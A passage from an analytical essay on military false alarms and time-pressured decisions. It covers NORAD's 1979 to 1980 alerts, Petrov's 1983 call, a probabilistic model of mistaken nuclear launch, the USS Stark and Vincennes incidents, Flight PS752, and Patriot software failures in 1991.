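Brown described the next few minutes in a memorandum to Carter, which is attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false, and they began to alert others. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. Within 60 seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed anomalies that a real attack would not have produced. After about a minute, NORAD noticed them too. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the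 radars showed none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display. The conference concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command plane had left without him.

Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* states that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on higher alert, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, describes a full alert. The headline of the 2020 posting says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which contradicts Brown's account. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, but he was defending his own department's system.

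The cause is equally unclear. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) repeats the usual explanation that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software simulating an attack during a computer test somehow moved into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

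The simulation looked like an all-out attack, so the pattern on the screens gave officers no reason to doubt it. However, the sensors were working and detected nothing, which was evidence against an attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists also notes that political tension was low, which made it easier to doubt the warning.

Real missiles caused the alarm of 14 March 1980, so checking the sensors could not resolve it. The Soviet Union had launched them from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, which was not unusual, but the computed "fan" of places that one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reports that SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. and that the emergency command plane began to roll at 9:32, when the threat assessment conference opened. The conference ended five minutes later,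 once officers had established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Only more tracking could have resolved this alarm, and a shorter deadline would have left it unresolved.

### June 1980: a failed chip

NORAD tested its communication lines by continually sending the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980, a chip in a communications device began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Different posts therefore received warnings of different attacks, and NORAD saw none of these warnings because it had no display of its own outgoing messages.

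For the night of 3 June, the senators' report gives the order of events, and a military talking paper, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, supplies most of the times. In Washington time, they were roughly as follows:

- **2:26:** SAC's display shows two submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of a launch.
- **2:27:** SAC's duty controller sends the alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display clears, and the crews shut the engines down but stay on board. Later SAC's display shows intercontinental missiles, and then the Pentagon's shows submarine missiles.
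- **2:39:** The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference.
- **2:51:** The duty officer opens a threat assessment conference, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **2:57:** The conference ends, and SAC's crews soon return to barracks.

Brown told Carter that officers had recognised the data as false within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers had three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. The duty officer called the threat assessment anyway, to make sure everyone knew there was no threat and to end the incident. So a threat assessment in the yearly count doesn't always mean anyone still believed in the threat.

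Odom's famous telephone calls to Brzezinski probably also came that night. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, recounts in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but that alarm came at nearly nine in the morning. Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour, and 2,200 is the kind of number the faulty chip produced.

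NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on the afternoon of 6 June the false data returned. SAC's crews again started their engines. This time, duty officers dealt with the alarm in a display conference, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the president's command plane did not move. The second alarm was almost identical to the first, but people now had an explanation for it. The comparison is imperfect because engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, but it suggests that an unusual alarm can become routine in three days.

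Having a ready explanation for false alarms can also lead controllers to miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for recognising the false data but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that began amid such data. No exercise or incident in the report shows whether they could have.

The military also changed SAC's instructions. Before June 1980, the SAC duty officer had to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. The new rule prevented one kind of false alarm but used some of the few minutes the bombers had to escape.

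### September 1983: five missiles

The best-known Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from a new satellite early-warning system. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, with its highest level of confidence, and then four more. About five minutes after the first report, Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he wasn't certain.

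In interviews years later, Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for reporting the Soviet missile warning of September 1983 as a false alarm. He expected an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, but the system reported only five. He did not trust the satellite system, which was new, and the operators watching the satellite images could not see a missile. Ground radars could not confirm the warning at first because real missiles would still have been below their horizon, and they detected nothing once missiles should have been in view. Investigators later traced the false reports to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

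Petrov's strongest argument, that five missiles were too few, assumed that an American attack would open with many. If one had opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, the same argument would have led him to dismiss a real attack. We know his reasons only from his own recollections. Barrett and colleagues class the incident as roughly equal to an American threat assessment that went no further.

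The grounds for dismissing an alarm varied widely, but the time that people needed did not:

| Alarm | What people saw | Grounds for dismissing it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June 1978 | A warning from one radar system | No earlier sensor had seen a missile | 7 minutes (conference) |
| 9 November 1979 | An all-out attack | Working sensors showed nothing | Under 6 minutes |
| 14 March 1980 | Real missiles that might reach North America | Impact in Kamchatka | 5 minutes (conference) |
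| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Silent sensors, no logical pattern, conflicting displays | 2 to 3 minutes, but about 31 to end the alert |
| 26 September 1983 | Five missiles | Too few missiles, an untested system, no visible missile | About 5 minutes |

Five minutes is fast enough to evaluate an alarm if the missile would take half an hour to arrive, but a missile that seems to come from a nearby submarine may arrive in five minutes.

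### The reported rule for a crisis

The Americans in these incidents had no particular reason to expect an attack that day. In a crisis, NORAD reportedly used a different standard. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading researcher on nuclear command, as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two justified high confidence. Once NORAD had strategic warning, meaning intelligence that an attack was imminent (National Security Archive, 2019), a report from a single kind of sensor could be enough.

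Requiring both satellites and radars to report an attack before raising an alarm may greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that on a given day each system has a 1% chance of a false report, independently of the other. The chance that both are wrong is one in 10,000, while the chance that at least one is wrong is almost 2%, about 200 times as high.

The rule can still be rational, because the optimal threshold falls when an attack becomes more likely. If a sensor detects 90% of attacks and gives a false report 1% of the time when there is no attack, its report multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. Strategic warning deserves equal weight if it raises the odds as much, which it might in a grave crisis. But it raises the odds equally for every alarm during the crisis, so it doesn't help distinguish real alarms from false ones.

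Blair also reported that NORAD feared sabotage and jamming. In a nuclear crisis, it could therefore treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as evidence of attack, even if the cause was a broken cable.

Something similar had happened during the Berlin crisis. On 24 November 1961, according to a list of mishaps from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC lost all its links to NORAD and with them its contact with the three early-warning radar sites. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* quotes a *New York Times* report that for four minutes it seemed that the United States might be under attack, and that planes with hydrogen bombs rushed onto runways around the world. SAC's commander suspected a signal failure and did not alert the president.

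Soviet and Russian procedures seem to have been similar. Barrett and colleagues cite a Russian account in which radar data alone could support an attack signal, but only under stricter criteria and after longer tracking. In a crisis, satellite confirmation might matter less than usual, and an attack on the warning system itself could be treated as the start of a first strike.

### How many alarms would stay open

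Barrett and colleagues built a model of these rules to estimate the yearly probability that the United States or Russia launches missiles in response to a false alarm. They treat false alarms as a Poisson process, with alarms arriving independently at a constant average rate. Each alarm then has some chance of passing every later safeguard. If alarms of type i arrive xᵢ times a year and a fraction pᵢ of them end in a launch, the yearly launch rate is the sum of xᵢpᵢ over all alarm types.

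For alarms at the level of a display conference, the first safeguard is that officers resolve them in time. The model gives the probability that they do not as

P(unresolved) = exp(−decision time / mean resolution time)

In the model, the mean time to resolve an alarm is most likely 3.5 minutes, within a range of 1 to 6. An American president who is ready to launch on a warning from one kind of sensor most likely has 20.25 minutes to decide if the alarm is for intercontinental missiles, and 3.25 minutes if it is for submarine missiles. With these values, the share of alarms still unresolved when the decision time runs out is exp(−20.25/3.5), or 0.3%, for intercontinental missiles and exp(−3.25/3.5), or 40%, for submarine missiles.

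Of the seven yearly counts of display conferences, the middle one is 149. At that rate a 30-day crisis brings about 12 alarms. If they all seem to be intercontinental missiles, about 0.04 of them should stay unresolved, which is a 4% chance of even one. If they all seem to be submarine missiles, the expected number is 4.8, and at least one is almost certain. Real alarms would be a mixture, and Barrett and colleagues treat every mixture as equally likely. The results also depend on how fast officers work:

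| Mean time to resolve an alarm | Open after 20.25 minutes | Open after 3.25 minutes | Open alarms in the crisis, all intercontinental | Open alarms in the crisis, all submarine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Practically none | 4% | Practically 0 | 0.5 |
| 3.5 minutes | 0.3% | 40% | 0.04 | 4.8 |
| 6 minutes | 3.4% | 58% | 0.4 | 7.1 |

For Russia the most likely decision time for a submarine missile is effectively zero, so almost every such alarm would still be open.

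An unresolved alarm leads to a launch only if someone escalates it to a missile attack conference and the leaders then decide to fire. The modellers have almost no data on the leaders' decision. They count one case from quiet times, the Norwegian rocket alarm of January 1995, and none from a crisis. In 1995, Russian radar crews thought a scientific rocket might be a Trident missile launched from a submarine. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, but Russia did not fire.

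Their rule for such gaps initially treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n cases without a launch, the average estimate of the probability of a launch is 1/(n + 2). That gives a one-in-three chance of a launch after an alarm like that of 1995 (n = 1), and one in two after an alarm in a crisis (n = 0). These estimates reflect a lack of data and provide little evidence about how presidents behave.

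The final estimates are correspondingly imprecise. In the June 2013 preprint, the mean yearly probability of a mistaken launch is 2% and the median 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm when tensions are low, the median falls to 0.3% and the interval runs from 0.001% to 5%, a 5,000-fold range. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends. In a later RAND report, Barrett notes that the United States does not appear to use any method consistently to assess this risk.

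If both countries credibly moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, decision times would lengthen. According to the formula, this would lower the median risk from 0.9% to 0.3% even if the detectors did not improve.

In the model, halving the number of false alarms lowers the estimated rate of serious ones by only about 6%. This is an artefact of the 1/(n + 2) rule, which the model also applies to the step from a threat assessment to a missile attack conference. The model has an average of about 0.86 threat assessments a year in each country, or some 32 over 37 years. As none is known to have gone further in the United States, the estimated chance that the next one will is about 1 in 34. With half as many threat assessments, the estimate rises to about 1 in 18. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge the effect. The estimated chance rises because fewer alarms give the modellers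 less evidence that the safeguards work, even though the safeguards themselves are no weaker.

Earlier modellers had reached more alarming results. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) concluded that under a launch-on-warning policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. Marsh had already criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assuming automatic retaliation once time ran out. Her analysis found accidental war improbable if commanders waited for stronger evidence and significantly more likely if they launched on warning. The main uncertainty is how a president would respond to an unexplained alarm, which counting conferences cannot resolve.

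### Independent alarms and a constant rate

The model assumes that false alarms are independent, but according to the talking paper, the same bad chip caused those of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. Shared causes bunch alarms together without changing their average number, and two alarms at once can seem to confirm each other. If 149 independent alarms a year each lasted 3.5 minutes, a new one would begin during an open one only about once in seven years, but a single faulty device can produce several false attack warnings in one night. The National Security Archive summarises a criticism by the political scientist Scott Sagan, that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 might have ended worse if Soviet missile tests had coincided with them.

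The exponential formula also treats all alarms as one population with one average duration. Most alerts in the record had a standard explanation, and unusual ones may take much longer to resolve. With a mean of 3.5 minutes, only about one alarm in 5,000 should last more than half an hour. Yet the alert of 3 June 1980 lasted 31 minutes, and there were only 999 display conferences on possible threats from 1977 to 1983. This single case is weak evidence, particularly since officers had recognised the data as false much earlier. But if a few alarms are of a different and slower kind, the 0.3% figure is too low, because it depends entirely on the slowest cases.

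The assumption that alarms are no more frequent in a crisis is harder to check. A government might suspend missile tests and maintenance when tension rises, which would reduce alarms, but forces also move in unusual ways and watchers report more of what they see. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes four simultaneous reports of Soviet military activity during the Suez crisis of 1956. The causes were a flight of swans, a routine air escort for the Syrian president, a bomber forced down by mechanical trouble, and a scheduled naval exercise. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to the National Security Archive. These are anecdotes, and there is no public count of alarms in a crisis to compare with the peacetime figures.

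Doubling the number of alarms would double the number still open at the deadline, but taking longer to close each one could have a larger effect. If nervous officers demanded more proof before closing an alarm, and the average time to close one rose from 3.5 to 6 minutes, the share of intercontinental alarms still open at the deadline would rise elevenfold.

The model also leaves out the effect of one side's precautions on the other. If bomber crews start their engines because of a false alarm, the other side's watchers may see real signs of activity. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert could set off a chain reaction in this way. One official would not rule it out, and said he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

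## USS Stark, USS Vincennes and Flight PS752

On a warship, the same few people may judge an alarm and decide whether to fire within minutes, whereas in missile warning officers judge the alarm and a president makes the decision. During the war between Iran and Iraq, US Navy crews in the Persian Gulf made both kinds of error in less than 14 months. In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing about 290 people. The official investigation of the Vincennes shootdown lists the Stark incident among the reasons the captain fired.

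### An attack that looked routine

The U.S. Navy (2018) has released a censored copy of the report by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated the attack on Stark. The crew had plenty of warning. At 8 p.m. on 17 May, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an American radar plane alerted them to an approaching Iraqi Mirage fighter. Another ship, USS Coontz, kept reporting that the jet was flying a "ship attack profile". At 8:15 Stark's captain told the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the watch in the combat centre, to keep a close eye on it. Shortly before nine he went to his cabin. The rest took eight minutes:

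- **9:01:** Stark's own radar picks up the jet.
- **9:03:** With the jet 43 nautical miles away, an operator asks permission to send the standard radio warning. The tactical action officer tells him to wait.
- **9:05:** The jet turns towards the ship at about 32 miles. Nobody notices.
- **9:07:** The jet fires an Exocet missile. A lookout reports a bright light, which the crew first takes for something on the surface. The tactical action officer sees that the jet has turned, and orders warnings.
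- **9:08:** The jet fires a second missile. An operator sends two radio warnings.
- **9:09:** Both missiles hit.

Iraqi jets had flown attack profiles on 13 and 14 May and twice that morning, so the alert was routine and had a standard explanation. The watch assumed that the jet would fly past and prepared to collect data for the report they would have to file. Sharp writes in his summary that they expected it to come no closer than 11 miles, but he records in his findings that at 9:02 an operator told the tactical action officer to expect a closest approach of 4 miles.

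The sensors detected the aircraft in time, but people misinterpreted the detection. Stark fired nothing. Its last-resort gun was on standby, the operator had gone to the toilet, and a sailor armed the decoy launchers only seconds before the first hit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. That is probably true of the system as a whole, but the gun had been intermittently failing one of its tests, and the crew had not fired it since March.

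### New rules and new expectations

In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that commanders received revised rules after the attack on the Stark, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. He added that a new notice in September 1987 warned everyone flying over the Gulf that American ships might act against aircraft that ignored their calls or flew in a threatening way.

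Stark's captain did not have to wait, though. The old rules already required him to take all possible measures to protect his ship, and included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Censors have removed much of both sets of rules, but the public parts suggest that the Navy changed what the rules emphasized more than what they permitted.

By July 1988 crews also had better reasons to expect an attack. American and Iranian forces had fought in April, when USS Wainwright fired on an Iranian jet that ignored the ship's warnings. Iran had since moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. A real rise in danger justifies a lower threshold for firing, so we can't tell how much the Stark attack alone contributed to the later error.

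In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than 1,700 airline flights crossed the area each week. Crews evidently recognised almost all of the airliners without challenging them, and could learn from this that an aircraft worth challenging was hardly ever an airliner. But Iranian military aircraft rarely attacked, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been on 2 February.

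### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late and followed its usual air corridor towards the two ships. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could compare the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the cruiser's radar and combat system.

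Much depended on IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Only military aircraft use Mode II. Times in the table are Greenwich time, and distances are in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance | Altitude on the tapes | What happened on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 miles | Just after take-off | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
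| 6:49 | 40 miles | About 4,000 ft | Vincennes sends its first warning |
| 6:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code and an F-14; a gun jams |
| 6:51 | 28 miles | About 7,000 ft | Vincennes announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 6:52 | 20 miles | 10,000 ft | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
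| 6:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | USS Sides, another frigate, sends a last warning; reports of falling altitude reach Rogers's adviser |
| 6:54 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | Vincennes launches two missiles, which hit at 8 miles and 13,500 ft |

The task force commander had agreed to the engagement but told Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable data link to check the identification.

The ships sent nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international distress frequency. Three of the military-frequency warnings addressed a fighter. On the international frequency, the three warnings from Vincennes identified the aircraft by course and speed, and only the last, from Sides, used its IFF code. According to Snopes, the crew did not use the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner would have been most likely to respond. Fogarty thought the pilot was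 probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to be listening for distress calls. The aircraft's silence was therefore weak evidence of an attack, because an airliner might easily have been silent too.

Several other signs also did little to distinguish an airliner from an F-14, so in signal detection theory each had a likelihood ratio close to one. The aircraft was flying straight at the ship, but the ship was within a mile of the centreline of an air corridor. The aircraft was a little over three miles off that line, but the corridor was 20 miles wide. No radar signals were detected from the aircraft. An F-14 can avoid emitting them, but this was an Airbus, and none of the three American ships detected its weather radar. The steady climb was more useful, and Fogarty called altitude one of the best indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

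Seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about the last four minutes, and General George Crist, head of US Central Command, estimated that he effectively had less than one minute to decide. The deadline depended partly on an assumption about the aircraft's weapons. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 miles, but an F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within two miles. At its speed, the airliner would have needed more than a minute after Vincennes fired to get that close, though the ship's missiles needed some of that minute to reach their target.

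### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Investigators found no error in the Vincennes's sensor data. Aegis recorded a continuous climb and only a Mode III code, and it was not designed to recognise aircraft types. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. This is the reverse of automation bias, since people overrode correct data from a machine.

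The equipment did make one mistake easy, because a separate IFF indicator accepted replies only from a selected range, which did not move with the aircraft the operator had selected. The identification supervisor left the range unchanged for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner flew on, his indicator kept interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground may have replied. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship. Nobody has identified the aircraft, but this explanation fits both the momentary Mode II reading and its absence from the tapes.

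The altitude reports are harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, said on the internal network that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. He may have read out the distance, which was falling, and others may have heard it as altitude. Memory probably added to the confusion. An air controller recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at 6 miles, which matches the tapes only for a moment 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling.

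### Expectation, stress, displays or the captain

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment," in which he became convinced that he was tracking an F-14 and then unconsciously made the data fit an attack. Three other crew members also reported a descent, but they may have been repeating his report, in which case theirs add little evidence.

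The crew of Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and saw it climb. Two of them thought it was the regular passenger flight, although Vincennes had called it an F-14, and their captain judged it no threat. This supports the idea that Vincennes's crew saw what they expected. But the comparison is rough, because Sides was not in the gunfight or in the aircraft's path, so its crew was also under less stress.

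The crew of Vincennes were certainly under stress. The ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell from the consoles, and the coordinator was eventually shouting. Stress can explain why people made mistakes, but not why the mistakes all pointed to an attack. A 1992 thesis in The Black Vault's archive focuses instead on organisation and context, and Fogarty's findings lend this some support. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a post beside him, where he also had to handle radio traffic, and an inexperienced officer had taken over the old post. As a result, reports went up the chain of command without a proper check.

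Display design also contributed. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude, so officers had to look away to a small readout to see it. This helps explain why no senior officer caught the error, but not how the false reports began. Rogers's adviser had a readout directly in front of him but did not check it, because he trusted the people reporting.

Others blamed Rogers for being too aggressive, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*. He had taken his ship towards the gunboats at high speed and never checked the altitude himself. But at 20 miles, when his adviser wanted to shoot, he held his fire because he had no electronic evidence to confirm the threat. Fogarty judged that Rogers had acted prudently given what he was told.

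The three senior officers disagreed about whether the misreadings mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, and censured the adviser. Crowe thought this report was unlikely to have been decisive, since it came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. He also argued that the aircraft would have counted as "assumed hostile" even without the F-14 label, and had the censure withdrawn. Crowe was not a detached judge, because he had made errors of his own about the flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that he first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its corridor. But if he was right, the consequences are worse than if Crist was, because the threshold for firing would have been so low that a crew reading every display correctly might still have fired on a late airliner.

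### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. World of Aviation reports that Iran had raised its alert level at about four that morning, during a confrontation with the United States over the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. According to Janes (2020), the unit was a Tor-M1, a tracked missile launcher that belonged to the Revolutionary Guards.

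This time the display was wrong because the crew had moved the unit without properly realigning it with north, according to the *Factual Report* from Iran's civil aviation authority. It showed every target 107 degrees away from its true direction, so an airliner leaving Tehran's international airport seemed to be approaching from the southwest. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) adds that the operator fired without the required confirmation from the military coordination unit. The military's coordination centre had cleared the flight for departure.

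FlightGlobal puts the start of Flight PS752's take-off roll at 06:11 and the first missile shortly before 06:15. The operator therefore had less than four minutes to decide, and presumably much less, because the aircraft first had to climb high enough to track. Like Flight 655, Flight PS752 was running late.

A wrong north alignment rotates targets' bearings but does not affect their distance, height or speed. The operator near Tehran might still have noticed that the target was climbing like an airliner, but his screen could not have shown him its true direction. Only someone else could have corrected this error, and communication with his superiors had failed. On Vincennes, a glance at a console would have shown that the reports were false.

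A Canadian forensic team doubts that this was one man's mistake. Its report, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, argues that so large an error should have been obvious to the unit's commanders, who had very likely been in contact with the operator about earlier departures. Iran maintains that the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54 and then stayed on standby until 06:07. The team's *Command and Control Failures* acknowledges that the crew had less chance to notice the error if standby meant that the radar was off. But Iran has offered no evidence for this account. Its final report of March 2021 also leaves out what the operator did to identify the aircraft, how well he was trained and who was supervising him. Without these details, we can't say how much of the error came from the display and how much from a low threshold on a tense night.

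### Displays and training after Vincennes

Fogarty recommended changes to address the specific mistakes. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted warnings to include the aircraft's IFF code, so that pilots would know which aircraft was being addressed. He suggested that some target drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, close to simulated attackers, so that crews would have to practise holding fire as well as shooting.

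McCarthy, Johnston and Paris recount that the two incidents also led to a research programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress). *Making decisions under stress* reports that the Office of Naval Research sponsored work on training, simulation and displays for seven years. Researchers put teams into a simulated combat centre, varied their workload and the ambiguity of the aircraft they met, and recorded each person's actions. One early study analysed the errors in ten such runs to work out what a better display would need.

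*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the resulting prototype. Baseline tests had indicated that existing displays served even experienced officers poorly. The prototype had six modules that combined raw data into a fuller picture of each situation. Its designers wanted to help officers reach a judgement either by recognising a familiar pattern or by building an explanation that accounts for the evidence. The second approach is particularly relevant to Vincennes, where the crew had a coherent explanation that did not fit the airliner's climb.

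McCarthy and colleagues describe a self-paced computer training system that taught both facts and procedures. By then, budget and staff cuts had shifted more training onto the ships.

Later TADMUS researchers reported that both the training and the prototype display improved performance under stress. They tested the training mostly on teams of three or five, and the display on pairs made up of a captain and a tactical action officer. These results come from simulators and don't measure how often a crew at sea would fire on an airliner or let an attacker through. The research did not end such mistakes. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter.

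## Patriot batteries in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot, the US Army's mobile air and missile defence system, has given its crews false data, whereas the crew of USS Vincennes misread correct data from their Aegis system about the airliner. Patriot batteries have both missed a real threat and mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. In 1991 a battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

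### The miss at Dhahran

A Patriot radar first searches with its whole beam. When it detects something that moves like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be next and sets a window, called the range gate, around that position. The system then processes only what appears inside the gate, and treats an object that appears there as a Scud.

On 25 February 1991 the gate was in the wrong place. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traced the fault to the system's clock, which counted time in whole tenths of a second. To make a prediction, the computer had to convert that count into seconds, in effect multiplying it by 0.1. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. From GAO's figures, each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds.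 The error reached 0.0034 seconds after an hour (36,000 ticks) and about a third of a second after 100 hours (3.6 million ticks).

A Scud covers several hundred metres in that time. GAO reported the clock error and the range gate shift. The figures in the last column are scaled up from an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
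|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

At a shift of 50% the missile is at the edge of the gate, and the system loses it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but GAO's text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the lower speed, the shift at Dhahran would still have been about 575 metres, at least four times the shift at which the system loses a missile.

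GAO does not explain why the timing error affected the prediction. The prediction depends on the interval between two times, and an error common to both would cancel out, so the program presumably converted them differently.

The battery never engaged the Scud. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that the attack also wounded 97 people. Restarting the system, which takes 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

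The Army had known of the problem for two weeks. Israeli crews recorded data from their Patriots, but American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office on 11 February, and a corrected program was ready on 16 February. But nobody used the data to calculate when tracking would fail. The gate shifted by 20% after eight hours, so by simple proportion it would shift by 50%, enough for tracking to fail, after twenty. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

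In the cases described earlier, more time provided more evidence and reduced errors, but at Dhahran, longer running time increased errors. The designers had expected a Patriot to operate for a few hours and then move. The battery at Dhahran ran much longer because it was guarding an air base against missiles that might come at any moment, and each software update required shutting it down for one or two hours.

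### Firing at nothing

Patriots had made the opposite error five weeks earlier. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts 20 times between 18 and 23 January 1991 when Patriots detected false targets, at which they fired 22 or 24 missiles. It separately counts at least 60 false Scud warnings, which commanders accepted for the sake of speed. Stray signals from radar planes, jamming equipment and airport radars had entered through the unshielded back of the Patriot radar, and the software treated them as targets. The computers fired without a human decision. Engineers changed the software and covered the backs of the radars with makeshift shrouds, and units switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire.

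A battery at Dhahran was credited with the first successful Scud interception on 18 January 1991, two days before the first real missile attack on the Kuwait theatre of operations, which included Dhahran. A shot at a false target is easily mistaken for a successful interception because no missile lands afterwards.

### Rules for classifying a track

The Patriot of 2003 classified radar tracks using criteria that people had programmed into its computer. A track gives an object's altitude, speed, direction and position. The system compared the object's flight profile, and any reply to its IFF query, with the criteria for each type of threat, and put the matching symbol on the crew's screens. The crew could open another display to check, for example, whether a supposed missile was flying at the speed of an aircraft.

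Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, although the crew can still abort the missile in flight. The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are far more likely, so the Army's guidance when it first fielded the system in 1984 was not to use automatic mode. But engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complex for people to control each step, and after 1991 the Army came to rely on automatic fire.

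### The Tornado

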